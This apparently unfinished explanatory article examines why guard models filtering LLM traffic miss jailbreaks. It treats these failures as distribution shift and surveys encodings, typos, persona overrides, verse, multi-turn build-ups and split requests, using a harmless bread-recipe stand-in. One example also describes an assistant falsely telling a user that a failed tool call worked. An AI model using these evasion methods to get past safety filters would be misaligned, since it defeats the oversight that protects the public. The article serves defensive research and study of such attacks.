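# Jailbreak attacks as out-of-distribution inputs: why models that filter LLM traffic struggle against them

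## What filtering models do and what "out of distribution" means

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies that offer LLMs to the public train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with building weapons, and many add a separate filter that screens the traffic going in and out. A filter that is itself a trained classifier is called a guard model, and the LLM behind it is called the target model. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the target model so that it gives help its safeguards should have withheld. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines jailbreaks as "unusual ways of prompting" a model past its safeguards. These prompts may work because they are unlike anything in the data used to build the safeguards. Machine learning researchers call such inputs out of distribution (OOD).

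### One message through a deployed system

An input filter reads a request before the target model answers it. The request often includes more than what the user typed. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company's classifiers run on every request to its Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models and also cover files, web search results, stored memory and content from connected services. If someone uploads a laboratory report and asks what the numbers mean, a line in the report could therefore trigger a classifier.

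If the input filter does not flag the prompt, the target model writes an answer and an output filter checks it. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes this arrangement in its Azure OpenAI service, where a set of classification models checks both prompt and answer. Some output filters read only the answer. An exchange filter also reads the prompt, which it needs to interpret a reply like "yes, twice a day". Chat assistants show their answers as they produce them, so a filter that waits for the complete text acts after the user has read most of it. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) therefore describes a version of its filter that checks the answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one).

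A filter can also work inside the target model. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and comparison of jailbreak filters, sorts them partly by whether they act before, while or after the target model runs. Filters that act while the model runs read its internal activations or gradients, so only someone with access to its internals can use them.

A flag can have several consequences. The simplest is a block, which replaces the answer with a stock refusal. Anthropic also reroutes some requests. When the biology classifier on Opus 5.5 fires, either before the answer starts or partway through it, the system reruns the request on the less capable Opus 5 and tells the user. Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning are blocked rather than rerouted. The mildest option is logging, as when Microsoft lets customers turn off blocking for a category and still receive an annotation with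 the type of risk and a severity level from "safe" to "high".

### How engineers build a guard model

Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, is old but clearly shows how a filtering model is built. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023, *Llama Guard*) started with a written policy of six categories of harm, including violence and hate, illegal weapons, and criminal planning. They took opening messages from an existing collection of conversations about harmful topics, had an internal Llama model write both cooperative and refusing replies, and asked in-house experts to label each prompt and each reply as safe or unsafe. The resulting dataset had 13,997 labelled pairs, about half of them with safe prompts. It covered the categories unevenly, with 3,915 prompts under criminal planning and 89 under suicide and self-harm.

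They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a general language model, on three quarters of the set. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a small set of examples of one task, after its pretraining on a huge body of text. The resulting model, Llama Guard, receives the policy and the conversation and outputs "safe" or "unsafe" as its first word. The probability it gives to "unsafe" serves as a score.

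Newer guards keep the same design but train on more data. Qwen3Guard's training set has more than 1.19 million samples, some written by people and many by other models, and includes a "controversial" label for cases where reasonable policies differ. It also pairs unsafe prompts with harmless ones of the same shape ("how to make a cake" beside a question about making a bomb) so that the model doesn't learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of harm. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) argues more generally that training a guard to output a single verdict encourages it to rely on whichever features separate the two labels, without learning more fully what unsafe text is like. Those features may not work on a different dataset.

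The ratio of safe to unsafe examples in the training data also matters. The Qwen Team found that doubling this ratio from an even split made the guard more permissive, so it labeled borderline cases safe instead of unsafe.

A score becomes a decision through a threshold, and the usual way to set one is to fix how many harmless conversations the operator will tolerate flagging. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, write this out. If $S(x)$ is the score of conversation $x$, they choose the threshold $t_\alpha$ so that

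$$\Pr_{x \sim \text{safe}}\big(S(x) > t_\alpha\big) = \alpha,$$

with $\alpha = 0.01$ in their main tests. The safe conversations here come from the same source as the guard's training data. On a different kind of harmless traffic the same threshold may flag far more than one conversation in a hundred, or far fewer.

If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, a service that receives a million of them a day would interrupt ten thousand. Operators sometimes accept a high rate of false positives. Anthropic's classifiers block some probably harmless requests on purpose, to be surer of catching similar requests that are harmful. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it wider for its Fable 5 model than for earlier models.

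### Three numbers that measure different things

Recall is the share of harmful items that a filter flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful answer. It describes the whole system, not just the filter, because an attack succeeds only if the filter lets it through and the target model complies.

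A filter's recall can be a poor guide to how often attacks succeed. Wang and colleagues ran nine attacks against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, behind 13 filter set-ups. Another LLM graded each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as success. With no filter, the attacks succeeded 23.7% of the time on average. Llama Guard, reading only the prompts, missed 70.4% of the attacks and lowered the success rate only to 22.7%. Apparently, the target model would have refused most of the attacks it flagged anyway. Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, flagged none of 315 harmful requests written in Bengali. Only 4.4% of them succeeded, the same rate as with no filter, so the success rate alone could have made the filter look effective.

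False positive rates depend just as heavily on which harmless prompts are in the test. Wang and colleagues used 805 everyday instructions and 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless questions that sound toxic. WildGuard, an open guard model, flagged more than 10% of the OR-Bench prompts when it read the prompt alone and fewer than 5% when it also read the answer. Reading the answer helps because alarming questions often have harmless answers, but it delays the filter, which must wait for the target model to write something.

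### Distribution shift, formally

Let $x$ be a text, $y$ its correct label, $f$ the guard model, and $\ell$ a penalty that is small when the guard's verdict is right and large when it is wrong. Let $P$ be the distribution from which the training examples came and $Q$ the distribution of what the guard meets in use. The expected penalty (the "risk") under each is

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big], \qquad R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

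Training reduces $R_P$, and a test set drawn from the same source as the training data also estimates $R_P$. $R_Q$ measures how the guard performs on real traffic from users and attackers. Distribution shift means that $P \neq Q$, so a guard can do very well on its benchmark and badly in deployment even if the benchmark was measured correctly.

$P$ and $Q$ can differ in several ways, which call for different remedies. Sometimes only the mix of inputs changes, while the right label for any given input stays the same. For example, a guard trained mostly on English may be used by people who write mostly in Spanish. If the training set contains some Spanish, engineers can make those examples count more by giving each training example the weight $w(x,y) = q(x,y)/p(x,y)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the densities of $P$ and $Q$.

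In other cases, the correct label changes even though the input doesn't. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives a recent example. The company had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It later rewrote the rules for what its classifier should catch, built new training data from them and retrained the classifier, after which about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. A question about a blood test that should have been blocked under the old rules should now be allowed, even with the same wording. Something similar happens when an operator adopts a guard built to someone else's policy. The Qwen Team says that guards and safety datasets follow conflicting policies, which means that some "errors" in published comparisons are disagreements about the label.

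The hardest case for a filter is an input to which $P$ gives no probability at all. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, show why reweighting is then no cure. The risk in use splits into two parts:

$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[w(x,y)\,\ell(f(x),y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\,\mathbf{1}\{p(x,y)=0\}\big].$$

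The reweighted training data can estimate only the left-hand term. The right-hand term covers all the inputs that the training data lack, so there are no examples to reweight. For example, suppose a guard errs on 2% of the nine tenths of traffic that its training data cover and on 60% of the remaining tenth. Its true error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 60% = 7.8%, but even perfect reweighting would give only the first term, 1.8%.

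The guard may still work on the region missing from its training data. Fang and colleagues trained classifiers to tell red points from blue on two squares of a two-by-two grid, then tested them on all four. The reweighted classifier did well on the squares it had no training data for in one arrangement of the colours, but failed completely in another. Their remedy requires adding a few labelled examples from the missing region directly to the training data.

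For language, "no probability at all" is an idealisation, since almost any string might turn up in a large enough collection of text. In practice it means so rare that the training set has no useful example. Fang and colleagues also point out that when two distributions differ, standard statistical tests cannot show whether one extends beyond the other. So even when it is plausible that a given jailbreak lies wholly outside a guard's training data, this is hard to check from the outside.

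### Judging an unfamiliar input and recognising one

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation means correctly labelling inputs that are unlike the training data. OOD detection means recognising that an input is unlike the training data, whatever its correct label. Feng and colleagues express the difference as two questions, "is this safe?" for generalisation and "is this something I've seen before?" for detection.

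They illustrate this with an assistant that can call outside software, such as a tool that adds items to a to-do list. In the guard's training data, these calls always succeed and the conversations are labeled "safe". After deployment, a call fails and the assistant tells the user that it worked. The guard passes the conversation because every training conversation with a software call was labeled safe. An OOD detector can detect that this kind of error message never appeared in the training data, although it doesn't assess honesty. It might measure how improbable the text is under a language model (perplexity) or how far the text's internal representation lies from those of the training examples (Mahalanobis distance).

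Detecting that a message is unfamiliar is not enough to decide what to do with it. Feng and colleagues include a set of harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili, which are as unfamiliar to their guard as many of the attacks. Blocking these conversations would be a false positive, even if the detector correctly identified them as unfamiliar.

### Unlike which data?

"Out of distribution" always means out of some particular distribution, and for a jailbreak there are at least three candidates. Take a harmless sentence:

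> How do I bake bread?

Base64 is a standard way of writing any data with 64 plain characters, so that it survives systems built for text. In Base64 the same sentence reads:

> SG93IGRvIEkgYmFrZSBicmVhZD8=

The encoded sentence is very probably OOD relative to the guard's fine-tuning data, the labelled safe and unsafe conversations, because a set like Llama Guard's, built from messages that people typed to an assistant, can hardly have contained much Base64. It is not OOD relative to the guard's pretraining data, which includes web pages and computer code full of Base64, for example in embedded images and email attachments. Whether it is OOD relative to ordinary user traffic depends on the service. A coding assistant gets Base64 every day, but it would be unusual on a recipe site. The plain sentence is familiar in all three comparisons.

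These differences affect what a developer can do. If an attack is missing only from the fine-tuning data, a few labelled examples may be enough to teach the guard to catch it, because the guard can already partly interpret the text. If pretraining never covered it, the guard may be unable to interpret it. A detector fitted to the service's traffic can flag an attack that is rare there without annoying many people, but it won't flag a common one as unusual.

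Feng and colleagues state that their test conversations are absent from the guard's fine-tuning data but not always from its pretraining data. They defend this choice by arguing that a model learns which behaviour is acceptable mostly after pretraining. They trained their own guards on a restricted dataset because commercial and open guards have been trained on so much safety data that it is difficult to find anything certainly new to them. The target model has its own training data too, so a prompt can be unfamiliar to the target model's safety training, to the guard's, or to both. Wang and colleagues list out-of-distribution inputs among the known weaknesses of target models.

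Researchers have four main explanations for why jailbreaks get past filters. The first, which is closest to the theory above, is that guard models fail to generalise from their fine-tuning data to attacks outside it. A rival explanation is that attackers adjust their prompts to the particular filter until one gets through, which could work even against a filter with very broad training data. A third is that the filter may process less of the exchange than the target model and use less computation on it, so the target model can interpret messages that the filter cannot. A fourth is that many jailbreaks may be ordinary requests that do harm because of who is asking or how the answers can be combined.

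## The main kinds of jailbreak and how each gets past a filter

These explanations fit some jailbreaks better than others, since a request in Morse code looks nothing like ordinary chat but one split into six innocent questions looks just like it. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families by how they work on the target model. It describes persuasion as exploiting patterns of social influence that the model learned from human dialogue, and encoding as creating "out-of-distribution requests". For someone building a filter, sorting jailbreaks by what the attacker changed is more useful, because that determines how much of the harmful content reaches the filter in readable form.

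The examples below use a harmless stand-in. Suppose a cooking service has banned bread recipes, and its guard model has learnt to flag questions like "How do I bake bread?" Here, a jailbreak is any way of getting the recipe despite the ban.

Many of the figures come from Bassani and Sanchez (2025), *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*. They tested 15 open models: 13 guards, including Meta's Llama Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and Google's ShieldGemma series, and the general model Mistral 7B with two sets of moderation instructions. Each model judged 100 bluntly harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones, all in English, first as written and then altered in various ways. On the unaltered prompts, the models missed between 0% and 28% of the harmful ones and flagged at most 3% of the harmless ones. The harmless set is needed because a guard that flags everything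 in an odd format has perfect recall in that format even if it can't tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Bassani and Sanchez tested the guards alone, so a miss means the prompt would have reached a target model, which might still have refused.

### Changed characters

The smallest change is to the spelling. People and target models can easily read "How do I b4ke br3ad?", and the answer will probably be an ordinary recipe that an output filter can recognise. An input filter has more trouble because a guard model reads tokens, and changing the letters of a common word breaks what is normally one token into several rare ones. If the guard's score depends heavily on the word "bread", the misspelling lowers it.

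Bassani and Sanchez altered only the keywords of each prompt. When they put one typo in each keyword, using whichever of five kinds of typo worked best for that prompt, the 11 models outside the Granite Guardian series missed 20% to 56% of the harmful prompts. Stronger disguises, such as leaving out the vowels or replacing letters with similar-looking symbols, raised this to between 30% and 69%. Llama Guard 3 8B, which accounted for more than half of guard model downloads from Hugging Face in early 2025, missed 1% of the prompts as written, 20% with typos and about 30% with disguised keywords.

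The four Granite Guardian models missed at most 7% under either treatment, but they also flagged 92% to 99% of the harmless prompts when look-alike symbols replaced letters. They had apparently learnt to treat odd spelling as a sign of harm, which is closer to OOD detection than to understanding the request.

### Encodings, ciphers, languages and veiled wording

Base64, Morse code and simple letter-substitution ciphers remove every recognisable word from a request, so the input filter receives a string with no obvious topic. A capable target model can often decode the string because its pretraining data included explanations and examples of these encodings. If the target model replies in plain English, an output filter can still catch the harmful answer.

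The Morse results show that most of the guards could not read the messages. Twelve of the 15 models missed at least 99 of the 100 harmful prompts and flagged no more than 4 of the 100 harmless ones. The other three caught between 70 and 100 of the harmful prompts, but also flagged between 94 and 100 of the harmless ones. Each model gave nearly the same verdict to everything in Morse, largely regardless of content. Bassani and Sanchez point out that most available guards learnt from datasets derived from one collection of conversations, HH-RLHF, which probably contained no ciphers. They did not test whether the general models underneath these guards could have decoded the messages.

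A prompt in a less common language can have the same effect, even if the user isn't trying to hide anything. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the open guard WildGuard missed 80% of the harmful Bengali prompts when it read only the prompt. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, missed 35%. Bengali has well over 200 million speakers, so these prompts are unusual only relative to the guards' training data. An output filter that is also weak in Bengali won't help if the target model answers in Bengali.

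Veiled wording hints at a topic in ordinary English without naming it, as in "What would I do with ground wheat if I wanted something to put under my butter?" The target model infers the topic and usually answers in explicit terms, but the input filter receives only a sentence about wheat and butter, words that are common in safe conversations. Bassani and Sanchez wrote veiled versions of their harmful prompts by hand because automatic rewriting often changed the meaning. The Granite Guardian models missed 3% to 9% of these prompts, and the other models missed 21% to 51%. Without a matching set of harmless veiled prompts, it is unclear whether the Granite models detected the implied topics or just flagged the oblique style.

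### Machine-optimised strings

Some attacks leave the question unchanged and add a string of word fragments and punctuation that means nothing to a person. A program finds the string by trying many small changes and keeping those that make the target model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. If the question is "How do I bake bread?", the target model and the input filter both still receive it in plain words, and the output filter receives an ordinary recipe.

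These strings are the clearest case of text that is unusual on the surface. Wang and colleagues tested a filter that measures how improbable a prompt's text is (its perplexity) and flags any prompt that scores higher than every prompt in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. The filter flagged 38% of the prompts with one kind of optimised string and none from the other eight attacks. WildGuard, which classifies prompts by their meaning, missed only 2% of the prompts with those strings.

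WildGuard did well because the search had aimed only at the target model. Bassani and Sanchez instead ran a search against each guard, using access to its internals. Adding a single token got harmful prompts past the guards 44.5% of the time on average. With four tokens, the guards missed between 81% and 100% of the prompts. This included Granite Guardian, even though its developers had put such strings in its training data. An attacker would also need the target model to still answer the prompt with the string added. Bassani and Sanchez think a string that does both is plausible, but they did not build one.

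### Personas and instruction overrides

Attackers can also tell the target model that its rules no longer apply. They might ask it to play a baker from a country where bread recipes are legal, or claim to be a developer who has switched the rules off. The request remains readable, and the answer usually contains the recipe, perhaps in the baker's voice. The guard's score can fall because the request is only a small part of a long message. A guard built from an LLM may also respond to the instructions in the message instead of just classifying them.

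Internet users have shared many of these wrappers as templates. Bassani and Sanchez combined 84 of them with each of their 100 harmful prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B missed only 10% of the resulting messages, but every prompt got past it with at least one template. The same was true for nine of the 15 models. The average miss rate is therefore a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who can try all 84 templates.

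MD-Judge, a guard from an academic group, flagged every harmful prompt in these templates, but also flagged 89% of the harmless ones. This suggests that the guard was responding to the template more than the request. An operator might still accept the false positives, since few people would put an innocent question in a jailbreak template.

### Persuasion, professional purpose and fiction

A request can be given a purpose, as in "I teach a baking class and need to explain bread to my students", or placed in a story, such as a scene in which a grandmother teaches a child to bake, and still be written in ordinary language. The target model understands both versions, the input filter receives text much like its safe training examples, and the output filter receives a lesson plan or some dialogue with a recipe in it. The stated purpose may also be true, so blocking the request could be a mistake.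 The Indian Express reported that the security firm LayerX had got past Claude's safeguards by claiming a legitimate security purpose. Refusing everyone who makes this claim could stop companies from testing their own defences.

One published fiction template asks the target model to imagine characters who create further scenes inside the first one. The Granite Guardian models missed at most 2% of harmful prompts in this template, but most of them also flagged nearly all harmless prompts in it. Bassani and Sanchez then reworded the template while keeping its logic, and the Granite models missed between 29% and 98% of harmful prompts. They conclude that both Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma may have been trained on the original template or something similar. That seems likely for Granite, but the rewording also made the attack more effective against every other guard, so part of Granite's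 drop in detection may have come from wording that hides harmful requests better. Memorisation is less certain for ShieldGemma, because it flagged none of the harmless prompts in the original template.

### Verse and other literary styles

A poem looks different from everyday chat, but a good language model can usually understand it. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, tested poetic jailbreaks on 25 chat models from nine companies. They wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each a short scene that ends in an explicit instruction. Their harmless sample describes a baker who guards "a secret oven's heat" and ends by asking how to make a layered cake. The 20 test poems got a harmful answer 62% of the time.

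Hand-written poems might be unusually effective, so Bisconti and colleagues also had another model turn 1,200 prompts from a standard safety benchmark into verse. With one attempt per prompt, the attack success rate was 8% for the prose and 43% for the verse. Three LLMs judged the answers by majority vote, and human annotators checked a sample. The rate rose from 10% to 72% for DeepSeek's models, but only from 2% to 5% for Anthropic's. The models tested were those of late 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

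*From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), by the same research group, argues that verse is abundant in pretraining data but rare in the data that teach models to refuse. This is an example of mismatched generalisation. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) found in experiments that no single poetic device was necessary or sufficient for the jailbreak to work, and that the effect came from accumulated irregularities and word substitutions.

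Other styles also work. Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, 2026) rewrote harmful prompts in five styles, including bureaucratic and theological prose, and tested them on 31 models. The attack success rate rose from about 4% to about 55%. They also asked the models to analyse each text, so the increase reflects the combined effect of the style and the task.

Bisconti and colleagues tested whether chat models refuse, and they list filtering systems among the things they did not assess, so none of these figures measures a separate guard. A guard might miss a poem for the same reason the chat model does, but an output filter can more easily catch the answer if it is in ordinary prose. An Anthropic spokesperson made a similar point in The Indian Express, saying of the company's layers of protection that "bypassing one doesn't bypass the others."

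### Gradual build-up and long contexts

A user can also approach a forbidden topic in small steps, asking about the history of wheat, then village mills, then a baker's working day in 1850, and finally, "How long did he leave it in the oven?" The target model can work out what "it" is from the earlier messages. An input filter that reads only the last message receives a harmless question about an oven, and an output filter that reads only the answer receives "about forty minutes".

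Giving the filter the whole conversation does not reliably stop multi-turn attacks. Wang and colleagues tested three guards that can take earlier turns into account. Prepared multi-turn attacks succeeded 23% of the time without a filter and 11% to 22% of the time with one of these guards. In another test, several LLMs planned the conversation together and revised their plan in response to the target model's answers. These attacks succeeded 91% of the time without a filter and 95% or 96% of the time with one, so the guards provided no visible protection.

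Giarrusso and colleagues blame part of the problem on the labels in the training data. Most guards are trained to recognise categories of harmful content, but the intermediate steps of a build-up may contain no harmful content. To catch a build-up early, a guard would need labelled examples of the steering itself. Their dataset has 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, in which 48 students tried to manipulate a model, and it labels the techniques the students used.

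An attacker can also hide a request in a single long message. If someone puts the bread question in a 200-page cookery manuscript, the target model may find and answer it. A filter with a shorter reading limit may never receive the page with the question, and a filter that reads everything has to pick out one sentence among thousands. The answer may still be easy for a filter to recognise.

### Split requests

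Someone who wants the bread recipe could ask what yeast does to sugar, why kneading makes dough stretchy, and at what temperature a crust browns. The target model answers each question correctly, and the user combines the answers. Neither an input filter nor an output filter receives a bread recipe. The low scores may even be correct for the individual messages, because each is a reasonable question about food chemistry.

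If all the questions come up in one conversation, a filter that reads the whole conversation may be able to connect them. *Speak Out of Turn* (Zhou, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama Guard judged far fewer such conversations harmful than GPT-4 did. If the user spreads the questions over several accounts, even a perfect filter that reads one conversation at a time lacks the information to connect them.

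Sometimes the pieces are all in one message, along with an instruction to put them back together. The filter then receives the whole request but has to reassemble it, as the target model does. Wang and colleagues tested this with SelfDefend, a defence that uses a second LLM to inspect the prompt. When the second LLM was instructed to judge directly whether the prompt was harmful, it missed 59% of these attacks. When it was instructed to summarise what the user wanted first, it missed 13%. Summarising first did not help against the prepared multi-turn attacks, where the miss rate was 70% with the direct question and 77% with the summary.

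### Disguised answers and combinations

Output filters can catch many of the attacks above because the answer is in plain language. An attacker can prevent this by asking for the answer in another form. For example, a bread recipe that calls the flour "snow" and the oven "summer" reads like a weather diary. The target model and the user have the key to these code words, but an output filter that reads only the answer does not. An exchange filter can use the key if it is in the prompt, and an input filter may detect the instruction to use code words.

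Bassani and Sanchez tested only prompts, and none of the nine attacks Wang and colleagues ran disguised the answer, so their results don't show how well output filters handle disguised answers. But red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) have used both splitting and disguised answers against strong filters.

Attackers often combine methods, since a change that hides the request from an input filter may not hide the response from an output filter. One published attack encrypts the request, adds the code needed to decrypt it and presents it all as a programming task. Bassani and Sanchez tested eight variants of this attack. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 87 of the 100 harmful prompts, counting the most successful variant for each prompt. In four variants, the smaller Llama Guard 3 1B flagged every harmful prompt, but it also flagged every harmless one.

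### Which attacks look unusual?

*DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides jailbreaks into those that visibly manipulate the structure of the text and those that keep it coherent while changing how the model interprets it. Its defence runs a separate check for each kind. The table below applies a similar distinction to the families in this section. Its entries describe typical cases, and "unusual" means unusual compared with ordinary English chat.

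| What the attacker changes | Unusual on the surface? | Meaning recoverable from a single message? | Visible in the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and characters | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Encoding or cipher | Yes | After decoding | Yes, if the answer is in plain text |
| Language | Yes, though normal for its speakers | Yes, to a filter that knows the language | Yes, to a filter that knows the language |
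| Veiled wording | No | By inference | Usually |
| Added machine-optimised string | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Persona or instruction override | Somewhat | Yes | Usually |
| Persuasive, professional or fictional framing | No | Yes, but not whether the stated purpose is true | Yes, but it may suit the stated purpose |
| Verse or another literary style | Yes, in style | By inference | Usually |
| Gradual build-up over many turns | No | No | Often only together with earlier turns |
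| Very long context | Only in length | Yes, if the filter receives all of it | Usually |
| Request split within one message | Often | After reassembly | Usually |
| Request split across messages | No | No | Only in pieces |
| Form of the answer | Sometimes | Yes, unless the prompt is disguised too | No, without the key |
| Several of these at once | If any part is | Depends on the best-hidden part | Not if the answer is disguised |

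How unusual an attack looks does not reliably predict whether a guard will miss it. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, WildGuard missed 3% of 1,000 jailbreak prompts collected from internet users and 2% of the prompts with optimised strings. It missed 50% of the requests split within one message and 76% of the prepared multi-turn attacks, which mostly read like everyday conversation. The Bengali prompts are an exception, since they look unfamiliar and WildGuard missed 80% of them. In the two kinds of attack it rarely missed, the harmful request is still there in readable English.

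Differences in available training data could also explain part of this pattern. Anyone building a guard can collect jailbreak prompts from the internet and train on them, but good examples of slow build-ups and split requests are harder to find.

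## The view that jailbreaks are a failure to generalise

On the generalisation view, jailbreaks succeed because of gaps in training data. Safety training covers only a small part of what people can write, and the features models learn from it don't work on jailbreaks, which fall outside that part. The idea comes from research on chat models, so applying it to filters requires care.

### Two ways for safety training to fail

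Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt's *Jailbroken* (2023) proposed two reasons why a chat model that refuses a plain harmful request might answer a disguised one. The first, which they called competing objectives, is that developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can bring these goals into conflict. Suppose a user of the cooking service asks for a bread recipe and tells the assistant to begin its reply with a cheerful promise to help. The opening is harmless in itself, and training discourages the model from refusing harmless instructions. But a refusal is an unlikely continuation of a promise to help. When Wei and colleagues replaced such a promise with a neutral greeting, the attack's success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%.

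They argue that this conflict is built into the training method. Reinforcement learning from human feedback adjusts a model $\pi$ to earn a higher reward $r$, which stands for people's preferences. The version that OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models also keeps $\pi$ close to an earlier model $\pi_0$ and good at predicting ordinary text. In simplified form, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big],$$

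where KL measures how far the two models differ and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the weight of each term. Safe behaviour counts only in the first term, so the model will give some of it up if that gains enough in the other two. A larger model trained on the same objective faces the same trade-off.

The second cause, mismatched generalisation, gives this view its name. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model acquires abilities in areas where it never learnt to refuse. Base64 is the standard example. GPT-4 learnt enough Base64 in pretraining to follow encoded instructions, but its safety data probably contained no inputs as unnatural as these.

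Wei and colleagues tested 30 prompting methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, all released in spring 2023 and since superseded. They used 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing and labelled the answers by hand. When asked plainly, GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests and Claude answered none. A Base64 attack raised these rates to 34% for GPT-4 and 38% for Claude, and the best combinations of methods raised them to 94% and 84%. For every request, at least one method worked on each model. They also tested the three best methods on 317 other requests, which they had not looked at while designing the attacks. At least one of the three worked for 96% of these requests on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude.

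The successful Base64 attack also asked for the answer in Base64, which complicates the explanation. When only the request was encoded, GPT-4 complied with 9% of requests and Claude with none, and both refused nearly all the rest. Their safety training therefore carried over to encoded requests fairly well, and failed mostly when the answer was in an unfamiliar form too. Wei and colleagues suggest that whether a model refuses depends partly on the words it has already written, which would also explain why the cheerful promise works.

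Claude v1.3 shows how narrow safety training can be. The model had apparently been trained against role-play prompts, and all of those tested on it failed, but it also refused a harmless question in the same wrapper and remained vulnerable to other methods. More recently, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) reported in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* that attacks an open OpenAI model mostly resisted individually worked much more often when combined. They interpreted this as support for mismatched generalisation.

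Wei and colleagues could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly, because neither company had published its training data. Their guess that the safety data did not cover Base64 is reasonable, but they inferred it from the failures it is meant to explain.

### Does safety have to match capability?

GPT-3.5 Turbo was almost immune to the Base64 attack because it couldn't read Base64. In 91% of cases, its answer was confused or off topic. The more capable GPT-4 understood the request and sometimes complied. Wei and colleagues concluded that each new ability gives attackers another opening, and that safety mechanisms must therefore be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a principle they called safety-capability parity. They applied this principle to filters, arguing that a less capable model that cannot decode Base64 will not recognise a harmful request written in it.

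Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, found some support for this claim. They compared specialised filters with general LLMs simply asked whether a prompt was harmful, and the best general LLMs did better. Two of the filters, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, recognised some elaborate jailbreaks but failed on simple encodings. However, the comparison put these two at a disadvantage because they look for signs of an attack, not for harmful topics. LLM Guard flagged at most about 3% of plainly worded harmful prompts in any category.

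*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a newer benchmark from an overlapping team, corrects for this by testing each specialised filter only on its main job. It evaluated 33 systems and found that the best specialised guards matched the best general models on plainly worded content. The general models did better on jailbreaks, largely because they raised fewer false alarms. The general models flagged a median of 14% of harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, against 50% for the dedicated detectors. Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, caught 95% of the harmful jailbreaks but also flagged 82% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 caught 91% and flagged 16%. Waibl and colleagues conclude that the dedicated detectors respond more to an attack's form than to its intent.

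Their results also limit the parity claim. Within a family of general models, newer or larger versions mostly raised fewer false alarms but rarely caught more attacks, and GPT-5.4 caught slightly fewer than GPT-5.2. What a filter has learnt to detect therefore seems to matter at least as much as how capable it is. Parity also depends on the model behind the filter, which this benchmark leaves out. General models caught a median of only 10% of requests drawn as ASCII art (large letters built out of smaller characters), but missing these requests is dangerous only if the target model can read them.

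### From the target model to the guard

The gap between broad pretraining and narrow safety data is almost the same for guards. Even with the million or so examples used for Qwen3Guard, fine-tuning can show a guard how to use no more than a fraction of what it learnt in pretraining.

GPT-3.5 Turbo was safe from Base64 attacks because it couldn't understand Base64. In a guard, the same inability is a weakness, because the guard may pass the message on to a target model that can understand it. Mismatched generalisation, as Wei and colleagues define it, covers only a guard that can read the text but doesn't use that ability in its verdict, so it excludes a guard that can't read Base64 at all.

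The direction of a guard's errors is also harder to predict than that of a chat model's. A chat model that has learnt nothing about refusing a certain kind of text will usually try to help. A guard has no such default, so its output on unfamiliar text depends on which label's training examples the text happens to resemble. This fits the Morse code results, in which different guards erred in opposite directions.

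Competing objectives mostly do not affect a pure classifier, because nobody rewards it for being helpful or for following the user's instructions. It outputs a single word, so an attacker cannot dictate a friendly opening that steers the rest of its output. Its operator must still balance missed attacks against false alarms, but does so with a threshold that no message can change. Some of the conflict returns if the filter is a general chat model with moderation instructions, because that model has already been trained to follow instructions in the text it reads.

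With enough persona templates to choose from, harmful prompts got past most of the guards that Bassani and Sanchez tested. Persona templates should have failed against guards if competing objectives were the only reason jailbreaks work. On the generalisation view, they succeed because a request surrounded by a page of role-play instructions is unfamiliar to a guard trained on short, direct questions, regardless of how those instructions affect the target model's goals.

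### Learning the wrong feature

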